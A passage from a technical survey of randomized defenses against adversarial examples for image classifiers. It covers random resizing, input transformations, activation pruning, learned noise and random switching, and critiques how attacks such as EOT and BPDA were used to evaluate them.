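| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% / 52.4% | 34.7% / 51.8% | 30.4% / 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% / 98.3% | 1.1% / 98.2% | 0.6% / 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% / 96.9% | 1.1% / 97.4% | 0.6% / 62.9% |

They acknowledged that the strongest attack would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" because defeating so many patterns at once would take extremely long and might not converge.

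The defense was also runner-up in the defense track of a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The team combined it with a network trained on adversarial examples. That entry scored 0.924, while the trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th of 107. But every defense in the contest faced the same attacked images, so the score is weak evidence of how well this one resists an attack aimed at it. The entry also averaged its predictions over 30 patterns, which removes much of the unpredictability meant to protect it.

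### Why an attack on fixed patterns overfits

The C&W perturbations exploited details of the patterns the attacker had chosen, so they often failed when the defense drew its own, much as an overfit model fails on new data. When the attacker used one fixed pattern, the attack fooled the network on almost every image under that pattern, but the defended network was still right 97.4% of the time, about as often as on clean images. When the attacker used 21 patterns, the defended network's accuracy fell to 62.9%.

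The choice of attacks made the overfitting worse. DeepFool and C&W are designed to keep the change small, so their images tend to end up close to the decision boundary, where a slight shift can undo the attack. Xie and colleagues examined this using images of 330 by 330 pixels, which fit on the 331-pixel canvas in only four positions. They attacked three positions together and tested on the fourth. Accuracy under C&W was 0.8% on the three positions and 70.2% on the fourth, and under DeepFool it was 0.9% and 97.2%. Under FGSM, which always makes the largest change allowed, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 38.8%.

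They took this as evidence that varied padding protects the network. The FGSM figures suggest instead that the other two attacks left no margin. FGSM also did better than both of them against the full defense when the attacker used 21 patterns. Athalye and colleagues, in their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, list this as a warning sign, because an attack with many steps should be at least as strong as an attack with one. The comparison is slightly inexact, since FGSM works under an ℓ∞ budget and the other two minimize an ℓ2 distance.

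An attacker can avoid the overfitting by drawing new patterns at every step. The attacker doesn't need all 12,528 patterns, because the noise in the average, *s*²/*m*, does not depend on how many exist. Using every pattern at each of 1,000 steps would take 12.5 million gradients per image, whereas 30 draws per step take 30,000. Even the exhaustive attack would have been possible, though slow, taking just under twelve hours per image at 300 gradients a second.

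### The 10-of-10 rule

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack the resizing defense on ImageNet images, with randomly chosen target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten random draws. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the targeted attack succeeded on every image.

They compare this with the 32.8% that the defenders had reported for their strongest attack. Most of the considerable differences between the two tests favored the defense in the second. The 32.8% is the result for FGSM, a single-step attack, with 21 patterns and a budget of 10/255, or 0.039. The new attack had a smaller budget, a harder goal and a stricter scoring rule. It also had many more steps, which is a legitimate advantage because a white-box attacker can take as many as needed.

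Suppose the model classifies an attacked image correctly on a share *p* of draws. It then misclassifies all ten draws with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 90% for *p* = 1% but only 35% for *p* = 10%. An attack that works on nine draws out of ten would therefore get credit for about a third of its images. If the model gave no correct answers in ten draws on each of the 1,000 test images, the average *p* was below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Because this rule is strict on the attacker, a robust accuracy of zero is very strong evidence that the defense fails. A moderately high robust accuracy would be harder to interpret, because it could come from images that the model misclassifies on most draws.

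### Cropping, variance minimization and quilting

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations. Two of them, JPEG compression and reducing each color value to 3 bits, involve no randomness. The others are:

- **Cropping:** the defense takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges them and averages the predictions.
- **Total variance minimization:** it keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest with the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them.
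- **Quilting:** it rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels taken from clean photographs. For each position it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million and picks one at random.

In slightly adapted notation, variance minimization solves

$$\min_z\ \lVert M\odot(z-x)\rVert_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where *M* is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV adds up the differences between neighboring rows and columns. An adversarial perturbation tends to be small and finely detailed, so the smoothing should remove much of it.

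They reported that their best defense eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Their gray-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights but does not know that the input is transformed first. In a harder gray-box test, the attacker had access to the networks they had retrained on transformed images. Accuracy was 41–50% with cropping, 31–48% with variance minimization and 31–40% with quilting, depending on the attack.

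They did consider an attacker who knows the transformation. They argued that this attacker would have trouble differentiating through quilting and would need a perturbation that works for the whole distribution of transformed images. The second point is correct, and EOT optimizes for such a perturbation. They left attacks designed against their defense to future work.

They also concluded that randomness is particularly crucial, because the two deterministic transformations did poorly in the gray-box tests. That comparison doesn't isolate randomness, because the three random methods also discard or replace far more of the image. Quilting stopped 80–90% of black-box attacks in an experiment where it always took the single nearest patch, so it was not random.

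Athalye and colleagues broke each transformation separately. They needed only EOT for cropping. They used BPDA, with the identity function as the substitute, for JPEG compression and the 3-bit reduction. They needed both techniques for variance minimization and quilting, and the averaged gradient was evidently still useful despite the substitute's bias. They report that every targeted attack on the strongest defense succeeded and that its accuracy was 0%, compared with over 60% in the original tests.

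The stated budget is inconsistent, though. They call it the smallest that the defenders considered and give it as a normalized ℓ2 distance of 0.01, but also as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel. Normalizing divides the change by the image's root-mean-square brightness, which is at most 1, so a change of 0.05 cannot have a normalized size below 0.05. If 0.05 is the right figure, the normalized distance would be around 0.1 for an image of middling brightness, more than the 0.06 in the defenders' comparison. They also repeat the defenders' remark that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who lacks full information about the process, but a white-box attacker has that information.

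### Averaging the wrong objective

By 2020 most new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, meaning an attack designed for that defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them, although almost all had undergone such an evaluation. The tools already existed, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without asking what the new one required. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

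One of the thirteen shows how EOT can fail for this reason. The defense is a detector that adds random noise δ to the input and watches how the logits change. If the network assigns *x* to class *y*, the detector computes for every other class *i*

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{large if noise changes the answer}}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{\text{large if the network is confident}}$$

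and rejects the input if any of these sums is too high. PGD makes the network very confident in a wrong class, which raises the second term. Combining PGD with EOT makes the wrong answer stable under noise and so lowers the first term, but the second stays abnormally high. The defenders had tried this combination and found that it rarely succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to match its logits, which also gave the adversarial input ordinary confidence. On CIFAR-10, where the defenders had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Averaging helped once they applied EOT to the logit-matching objective, and the detector then caught none of the attacks.

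Another of the thirteen shows why an evaluator might want something like the 10-of-10 rule. It is a classifier that computes its scores from ten random latent vectors per class. These scores vary so much that the model misclassifies an unmodified test image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker can resubmit the image until the model gets it wrong. A few thousand tries with random perturbations brought accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, below 50%. Under the 10-of-10 rule, an image that fails by chance 10% of the time would count as broken once in ten billion trials.

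### The same defenses with one draw per step

These successes made EOT look necessary against random defenses. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating five of the published attacks with *m* = 1, using the original code. The original attacks had all reached 100% success.

| Defense | Earlier attack (*k* × *m*) | Step size | Re-run, *m* = 1 (*k*) | Step size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
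| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
| Detection with added noise | 100 × 40 | 0.2/255 | 4,000 | 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

The re-run needed 150 times fewer gradients for resizing, 30 times fewer for cropping and the same number for the detector. The *k*-winners-take-all network is the deterministic one with the discontinuous activation function, and the attacker adds the noise.

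Gao and colleagues attribute the result to implicit averaging across steps. PGD draws new randomness at each step, so if the steps are small, the total movement over many steps reflects many draws. Most of the re-runs fit this explanation. Against random cropping, for instance, Gao and colleagues cut the step size by a factor of 100, and the attack then beat a vote over 30 crops while using one crop per step.

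The resizing result is harder to explain this way. The attack's listed step size of 0.1 is more than three times the budget of 8/255. If both numbers are on the same scale and the attack uses the sign update, every step moves each pixel to one end of its allowed range. The signs of the last gradient then determine the final perturbation, and earlier draws affect it only by determining where the attacker computes that gradient. A simpler explanation is that mild resizing leaves most of the important gradient signs unchanged, so a single draw already gives a fair estimate of them.

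The table shows that EOT was unnecessary for these five defenses, but most of the success rates are at or near 100%, so it can't show that averaging was useless. For the detector, the success rate was 96.1% without EOT and 100% with it at equal budgets, which suggests a small benefit, although Gao and colleagues did not tune the step size further. They also say that the re-runs do not invalidate EOT as part of a stronger evaluation. They advise tuning standard attacks first, because starting with EOT can hide the fact that a much weaker attacker would have succeeded.

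### Where the noise is strong

Gaussian noise gave the opposite result. The noise had a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, about sixteen times ε, and the defender took a majority vote over 500 draws. PGD-100 with EOT-10 beat PGD-1,000 with one draw per step by 40.3% to 34.8%. With roughly 1,000 images, that 5.5-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, even ignoring that both attacks used the same images, so it is probably real. Both attacks used only 1,000 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 for the EOT attack on random resizing.

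This defense disrupts the network much more than resizing does. Resizing and padding lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points, even in a network that was not retrained for them. For σ = 0.5, Gao and colleagues had to use a network trained on noisy images, and even that one had an accuracy of only 57%. A random transformation that barely affects a network's answers also tends to have little effect on its gradients. This tendency leads to their second argument, which concerns the drawbacks of strong randomness.

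### Robustness against invariance

A classifier *F* is invariant to a random transformation *t* if *F*(*t*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every draw and every image. Transforming the input gives such a classifier no protection because its predictions stay the same. Yet defenders normally train the network on transformed images to make it more invariant, since otherwise its accuracy on clean images suffers. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off in a small example.

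The input is a single number *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *y* and variance 1, where the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The undefended classifier returns the sign of *x*. The attacker moves *x* by ε towards the wrong side. The defense adds a random θ with mean 1 and variance σ², and the classifier returns the sign of *x* + θ − *k*. An untrained classifier has *k* = 0, so it does not correct for the shift from θ. Training moves *k* to 1. A majority vote over very many draws of θ then removes the remaining noise, which recovers the undefended classifier.

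They measure invariance by the probability that the defended and the undefended classifier agree on a clean input. Robustness is

$$\Pr\big[F_\theta(x+\delta)=y\ \big|\ F_\theta(x)=y\big],$$

the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The theorem says that as *k* moves from 0 to 1, and the defender then adds the vote, invariance rises and this robustness strictly falls. The proof sets ε = σ = 1.

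With Φ as before and Φ_σ(*u*) = Φ(*u*/√(1 + σ²)), the three cases are

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)},\qquad \frac{\Phi_\sigma(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi_\sigma(1)},\qquad \frac{\Phi_\sigma(-\varepsilon)+\Phi_\sigma(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi_\sigma(0)+\Phi_\sigma(2)}$$

for the undefended, the trained and the untrained classifier. A smaller attack, with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, gives the following values.

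| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Conditional robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, or defended with a large vote | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| Defended, trained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Defended, untrained | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |

The classifiers rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. The untrained classifier is the most robust by the conditional measure, but it gives the fewest correct answers under attack. It scores well because the noise makes it misclassify many inputs before any attack, and the measure excludes those inputs. The remaining inputs tend to lie far from the decision boundary and are the hardest to attack.

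At ε = 1, the value used in the proof, this is the entire effect. The attacked classifier is right exactly half the time for every *k*, so conditional robust accuracy equals 1/(2 × clean accuracy). That gives 59.4% for the undefended classifier, 65.8% for the trained one and 70.4% for the untrained one. In this setting, the theorem's claim that robustness falls is equivalent to its claim that clean accuracy rises. With a stronger attack, the noise does raise unconditional accuracy, but at ε = 1.5 the figures are still only 0.309, 0.362 and 0.391, all worse than chance.

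The formula also uses the same θ before and after the attack, although a real defense would draw a new one. With independent draws, at ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, conditional robust accuracy drops to about 0.72 for the trained classifier and 0.75 for the untrained one. Both are below the undefended 0.82, so the defense no longer appears to help, even under the conditional measure.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this robustness results from errors the defense introduces, and that this is an unusual meaning of the word. Their main point, that the transformation gives an invariant model no protection, does not depend on this measure of robustness. But the theorem is weak evidence that less invariance makes a model safer in any sense a user would care about.

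They also tested the trade-off on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Before the network had trained on noisy images, a targeted attack was nearly infeasible at σ = 0.3 and above. Training made the same attack much more effective. The success rate is again conditional, since it excludes images that already meet the attack's goal before any perturbation. A second difficulty is that the attack used 200 steps with *m* = 1. A network that reacts strongly to noise probably has noisier gradients too, so the attack may have been weakest in the cases where the defense looked strongest. They reply that comparing the same attack before and after training is enough. That would be true if the attack came equally close to its optimum both times, but their own result at σ = 0.5 gives reason to doubt that it did.

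In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a shorter account for a general audience, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write that they know of no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, apart from randomized smoothing used to certify a decision. They expect it to hinder a black-box attacker with few queries, who cannot average the noise away. The example above suggests reporting both clean accuracy and the share of all test inputs that remain correct under attack when testing such a defense. Accuracy on a subset of images can still be useful if the subset is selected using the undefended network, as in the resizing experiments, because the defense then cannot improve its score by misclassifying difficult images before the attack.

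## Random activations and noise in the weights

A defender can randomize the computation inside the network instead of the image. Some of these defenses delete or disturb activations, while others draw new weights for every forward pass. They are harder to judge than random resizing because training can change how much randomness remains, and because many of them also train the network on attacked images. This adversarial training protects a network even without noise.

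### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, apply their method to a finished network without retraining it. In a layer with activations *h*₁, …, *h*ₐ, the defense takes four steps:

1. It gives activation *j* the probability *p*ⱼ = |*h*ⱼ| / Σₖ|*h*ₖ|.
2. It draws *r* times from these probabilities, with replacement.
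3. It sets every activation that it never drew to zero.
4. It divides each survivor by *q*ⱼ = 1 − (1 − *p*ⱼ)ʳ, the chance of being drawn at least once.

The division keeps the expected value of each activation at *h*ⱼ. Suppose a layer has activations 5, 3, 1 and 1, and *r* = 4. The largest survives 94% of the time and becomes 5.3. Each activation of 1 survives 34% of the time and becomes 2.9 when it does. With as many draws in each layer as the layer had activations, the defense lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 89.8% to 83.3%.

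Dhillon and colleagues averaged gradients when they attacked their own defense. They used 100 draws, or 1,000 in one test, but mostly for a single FGSM step. They also ran a short iterative attack with steps of 1/256 and ten draws per step. At a perturbation budget of 4/256, the defended network kept 76.7% accuracy. When the same attack took its gradients from the unpruned network, accuracy fell to 50.8%. They explain that gradients through the pruned network are noisier and take more computation. But an attack that ignores the defense should not beat one that takes it into account, so this result suggested masked gradients.

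### A broken defense and a faulty copy

Athalye and colleagues wrote that the defenders had tested only a single-step attack, but the March 2018 version of the defenders' paper also includes a short iterative attack. Athalye's group averaged ten gradients per step, fixed a numerical instability caused by dividing by numbers close to zero, and reported 9% accuracy at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

Those figures come from a faulty re-implementation of the defense in the 2018 study, as Carlini (2020) reports in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The original attack is not effective against a correct version, but a slightly adapted attack that uses BPDA reduces accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031. Carlini adds that he should have noticed his error when his re-implementation needed a different hyperparameter from the one in the original paper.

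The defense therefore fails, but averaging alone did not break it. The ten-draw attack is also not evidence that an attacker can safely ignore how pruning probabilities depend on the image. Gao and colleagues later reached 100% success with one draw per step, but they used the original attack's code, so their result has the same weakness unless someone had corrected the code by then.

The scaling in step 4 may explain why plain averaging was not enough. Write *ĥ*ⱼ for the activation after pruning and scaling. If the attacker differentiates *h*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ for the survivors, with the other activations fixed, and averages over draws, the result is

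$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat h_j}{\partial h_j}\right]=1-\frac{r\,p_j(1-p_j)^r}{q_j}.$$

The expected value of *ĥ*ⱼ is *h*ⱼ, so the correct derivative is 1. In the example above, the averaged derivative is 0.87 for the largest activation but only 0.24 for the smallest ones, because averaging gradients leaves out the effect of *h*ⱼ on the probability of survival. If the backward pass treats *q*ⱼ as a constant, each survivor has derivative 1/*q*ⱼ and survives with probability *q*ⱼ, so the average is 1. That would be a suitable BPDA substitute. Another is the unpruned network, whose gradients had already worked better in the defenders' test.

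### Noise of a preset size

Random Self-Ensemble adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, during training and use. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) set the noise's standard deviation by hand, usually at 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others. The defense averages the class probabilities from 50 passes, although about ten were enough for good clean accuracy. Training has to include the noise, because clean accuracy fell to around 20% when they added it to an ordinary network only at test time.

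They attacked the defense with a C&W attack adapted to the ensemble. The attack minimizes *c* · *g*(*x*′) + ‖*x*′ − *x*‖², where *g* measures how far the attack is from success. At *c* = 0.03, the defended CIFAR-10 network had 86.06% accuracy and the undefended one had 8.93%. At *c* = 0.2, their accuracies were 34.75% and 2.19%.

These accuracies don't correspond to a fixed perturbation budget. With a small *c*, the attack may return a tiny change that fails instead of a larger one that succeeds, even when a successful image exists within a reasonable budget. Their comparison by distance is more informative. At an average distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the undefended network but only about 20% of the time against the defended one. Above an average distortion of about 0.93, a single noisy pass was more accurate than the ensemble. They suggest that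 most noisy versions of the network are wrong at that level of distortion, so voting makes an error more likely.

Noise can protect the network in two ways, and averaged gradients remove only one of them. For noise with a small standard deviation σ, the training loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\ell(f_\epsilon(x),y)\approx \ell(f_0(x),y)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_\epsilon^2\,\ell(f_0(x),y)\big).$$

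The second term penalizes curvature, so training favors weights that make the network less sensitive to small disturbances. That benefit may persist if the defender later turns the noise off. The noise also distorts the attacker's gradients at test time, but averaging can undo this. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained with noise did worse under weak attacks when they removed the noise at test time. They attribute the difference to the ensemble effect, but removing the noise also made the network easier to attack.

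*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* tested a similar defense on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. The recommended noise reduced clean accuracy to 60%, so the paper used noise ten times weaker. Targeted PGD succeeded every time against this version at ε = 8/255. This rules out the weaker version as a useful defense, but not the version with the recommended noise.

### Why learned noise shrinks

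Later defenses learn the strength of the noise during training. Parametric Noise Injection learns a single strength for the Gaussian noise it adds in a convolutional layer, while Learn2Perturb learns a separate strength for each parameter. The Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Network (SE-SNN) adds learned noise only at the second-to-last layer, and Weight-Covariance Alignment (WCA) learns noise that is correlated across channels. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues note in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) that all four defenses include a term in the training loss that rewards noise, to keep it from shrinking to zero.

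An approximation of the training loss shows how training can remove noise from the weights when the noise level is learned. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the noise on weight *i*, and *H*ᵢ the curvature of the loss in that weight. The noise adds about *H*ᵢσᵢ²/2 to the loss, and its derivative with respect to σᵢ is *H*ᵢσᵢ. If the curvature is positive, a training step with learning rate η multiplies σᵢ by 1 − η*H*ᵢ. With η*H*ᵢ = 0.01, σᵢ falls by about 95% after 300 steps.

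Adv-BNN, a defense by Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, shows how such a reward works. It draws every weight from a normal distribution with a learned mean μᵢ and a learned standard deviation σᵢ. A network that learns a distribution over its weights in this way is a Bayesian neural network. The training loss includes a penalty for moving away from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*₀. In slightly adapted notation, the penalty for one weight is

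$$\frac{\kappa}{N}\left[\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12\right],$$

where *N* is the number of training images and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm grows without limit as σᵢ approaches zero. Adding the cost *H*ᵢσᵢ²/2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{N H_i/\kappa+1/s_0^2}.$$

Weights to which the loss is sensitive therefore receive little noise. Where the curvature term dominates, reducing κ tenfold cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about three. Liu and colleagues recommend a smaller κ for large networks and small datasets, and mention that it can also recover lost clean accuracy. If κ is small enough, the network becomes nearly deterministic and gives almost the same gradient on every draw. An attack then gains almost nothing from a larger *m*, and an evaluator could mistake this for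 resistance to EOT.

### What the noise adds to adversarial training

Liu and colleagues concede that a Bayesian network has no defensive effect by itself, so they trained Adv-BNN on PGD examples and compared it with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.035, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack drew new weights at each step instead of averaging gradients over several draws. They expected the noise to cancel out over many steps, and found that 1,000 steps did little more damage than 20.

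In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the test with the released models on STL-10, a dataset of 96-by-96-pixel photographs. At each of 150 steps, he averaged the gradients from several weight draws, but he does not report the number of draws. He also tuned the baseline, ordinary adversarial training, which had been rather weak.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.035, one draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
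|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Liu and colleagues | 63.2% | 27.4% | – | 7.0% | – |
| Adversarial training, Zimmermann | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

At the smaller budget, Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points. The better attack removed 7.3 points of that lead, and the better baseline removed 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At the larger budget, its 14.1-point lead became a 2.2-point deficit. Training Adv-BNN on averaged attacks put it ahead again by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but Zimmermann says the choice of hyperparameters could explain such a small advantage.

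He concludes that there is no strong evidence that the noise helps. That is fair for robust accuracy, but the methods also differ in clean accuracy. The tuned baseline lost more than nine points of clean accuracy. The original Adv-BNN nearly matched its robust accuracy at ε = 0.035, with clean accuracy six points higher. The noise may therefore improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at small budgets. Testing this would require comparing the methods at equal clean accuracy.

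Like Liu and colleagues, Zimmermann found that averaging gradients strengthened the attack but taking more steps did not. This can happen when the steps are too large for such noisy gradients. If that happened here, smaller steps might have worked as well as averaging, but neither test varied the step size.

Dhillon and colleagues also combined pruning with adversarial training. Accuracy was about the same with and without pruning for small perturbations, but nearly eight percentage points higher with pruning at perturbation sizes of 16/256 and 32/256. These figures come from a one-step attack, so they are weak evidence that pruning helps.

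### Averaging over nearby points

Eustratiadis and colleagues argue that EOT leaves another problem unsolved. It gives a better estimate of the gradient at *x*, but no information about the gradient at a nearby point *x* + δ. If the loss is rugged, the gradient at *x* may point uphill only for a tiny distance, and a normal PGD step goes well beyond it. They therefore attack a smoothed loss, the average of *L* over Gaussian noise added to the image. For *n* nearby points and *m* draws of the defense at each, the estimate is

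$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f_j(x+\delta_i),y\big),\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They used *n* = *m* = 16, or 256 gradients per step, and found σ = 0.05 suitable. If σ is too small, all the points lie in the same dent in the surface, and if it is too large, their gradients have little to do with *x*.

They tested the four learned-noise defenses, whose original evaluations had all used EOT, and two deterministic ones. *k*-winners-take-all replaces the activation function with a discontinuous one that keeps only the *k* largest activations. Anti-Adversaries adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss jump. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the random defenses, they had retrained the networks.

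| Defense | PGD-10 | Smoothed PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Smoothed PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing strengthened every attack, including the one on WCA, a defense the same researchers had proposed a year earlier. It also helped a black-box attack that estimates gradients from differences between outputs. The accuracy of Parametric Noise Injection, for example, fell from 62.1% to 54.3%.

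For some defenses, though, the number of steps mattered more than smoothing. Against Learn2Perturb, going from 10 to 100 steps reduced accuracy by 35.6 points, while smoothing the ten-step attack reduced it by 8.9. Even with 16 draws at each step, the plain 100-step attack would use 1,600 gradients, fewer than the 2,560 in the smoothed ten-step attack. The plain attack was also stronger against Parametric Noise Injection and SE-SNN. Small steps visit many nearby points, so they do some of the smoothing themselves. But ten smoothed steps reduced accuracy more than 100 plain ones against WCA and the deterministic defense *k*-winners-take-all, and about as much against Anti-Adversaries, which is also deterministic.

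Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested the two kinds of averaging separately in ten-step attacks. Parametric Noise Injection kept 50.6% accuracy with neither, 49.1% with EOT-16, 48.7% with 16 nearby points, and 34.8% with both. They conclude that the methods complement each other. But the combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each method alone used 16. It therefore sampled the defense's randomness up to 256 times, and some of the improvement may come from the extra draws. Each method alone was still weaker than the combination when raised to 32 samples, but that is only an eighth of 256. Testing EOT-256 without nearby points would separate the two explanations.

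The plots they use to show ruggedness are similarly ambiguous. If the model draws new noise at every plotted point, the surface looks jagged even when the expected loss is smooth. For a deterministic network, the jaggedness must come from the loss itself.

Their theoretical guarantee does not help much either. It bounds the error in the estimated smoothed loss, not in its gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, σ = 0.05, 16 points and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.5 times the largest variation in the loss that the proof allows, so any estimate within the possible range would satisfy it.

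### Jumps in a deterministic loss

EOT over the model's own randomness doesn't help against *k*-winners-take-all because every draw is identical. The gradient at each point is exact, but a small change to the image can alter which activations are among the *k* largest, making the loss jump. Averaging over input noise shows the attacker how the loss varies at a larger scale.

As with rounding, averaged gradients can miss the jumps, and they can even point the wrong way. For example, a loss might fall at a rate of 1 inside each narrow interval and jump up at every border by three times the interval's width. It would rise at a rate of 2 overall, but its slope would be −1 wherever it exists, so the average slope over any number of nearby points would also be −1. An attacker can detect the rise by comparing loss values across borders, as the estimator based on Stein's lemma does. Averaged gradients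 work against *k*-winners-take-all only to the extent that the slopes between jumps agree with the larger trend.

They evidently agree to some extent, because smoothing lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 30.7% in the 100-step test. The defense still looks moderately robust at that level. However, an earlier attack that used 1,000 noisy samples per step completely broke a different *k*-winners-take-all network. The remaining accuracy here is therefore more likely to reflect the limits of using 16 nearby points than real robustness.

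### Random switching and a plateau at ten draws

Hierarchical random switching splits a network into blocks and gives each block several channels, which share a structure but have different weights. For every input, the defense picks one channel per block at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. The defender trains the first block's channels one at a time, each with its own temporary upper layers, then freezes the channels and trains the next block while the first one switches. Two blocks with 30 channels each give 900 possible networks. On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy by only 0.48 points.

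At ε = 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded on 51.1% of images, and a version using the C&W loss succeeded on 54.5%. The same attacks succeeded every time against pruning, dropout and weak Gaussian noise, which the defenders had tuned to similar clean accuracy. These figures slightly overstate the defense's robustness, since a targeted attack that misses its target may still cause some other error.

The defenders' explanation for the difference is plausible. In the other three defenses, all random versions are variations on one base network, so an attacker can switch off the randomness, attack that network, and do about as well as with EOT. Random switching has no base network, and attacking one fixed path worked worse than using a new path at each step.

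*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* also tested the effect of *m* and found that averaging improved the attacks only marginally, with no significant gain beyond ten draws. The paper advises caution about concluding that the attack has reached its limit and that the remaining accuracy is real. The same pilot test included a Gaussian defense with stronger noise that also seemed insensitive to EOT, and the defenders did not regard this as proof that it was resistant.

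Very noisy gradients can produce such a plateau. Suppose a derivative's mean is one hundredth of its standard deviation across draws, and the draws are normally distributed. The sign of the average is wrong 48.7% of the time with 10 draws, 48.2% with 20 and 46.0% with 100. An evaluator who doubled *m* would see almost no change, although 10,000 draws would reduce the error rate to 16%. Random switching had the most variable gradients of the defenses compared. The standard deviation was 0.80 for its 900-path version, compared with 0.03 for pruning. The defenders point out that gradient variation and resistance to PGD rise together. This would happen whether randomness made the network more robust or only weakened the attack.

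The listed step size of 0.1, the same as in the re-run against random resizing, is another reason for doubt. If it is on the same scale as the budget, the gradient signs from the final step alone determine the finished image, so the attacker benefits from only about ten draws, even though the attack makes a thousand (ten at each of a hundred steps).

An attacker could compute the exact average gradient here instead of sampling. The two blocks are split after the first fully connected layer, so the lower block contains all the convolutions, which account for most of the computation. For each of the 30 lower channels, the attacker can add up the gradients from all 30 upper channels and send the sum back through the convolutions once. The exact average over all 900 networks therefore takes 30 passes through the convolutions, only three times as many as EOT-10. If PGD with this gradient and small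 steps still failed on half the images, gradient noise could not be the reason.

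## Barrage of Random Transforms

A defender can also chain many weak transformations together. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) pass each image through several transformations from a pool of 25, in random order and with random strengths. The defense, BaRT, kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet against an attack that combined EOT with BPDA, 24 times the accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined this kind of defense and found that the attack had used poor gradients, and that plain EOT works poorly against so much randomness even with exact gradients.

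### Many weak defenses in a row

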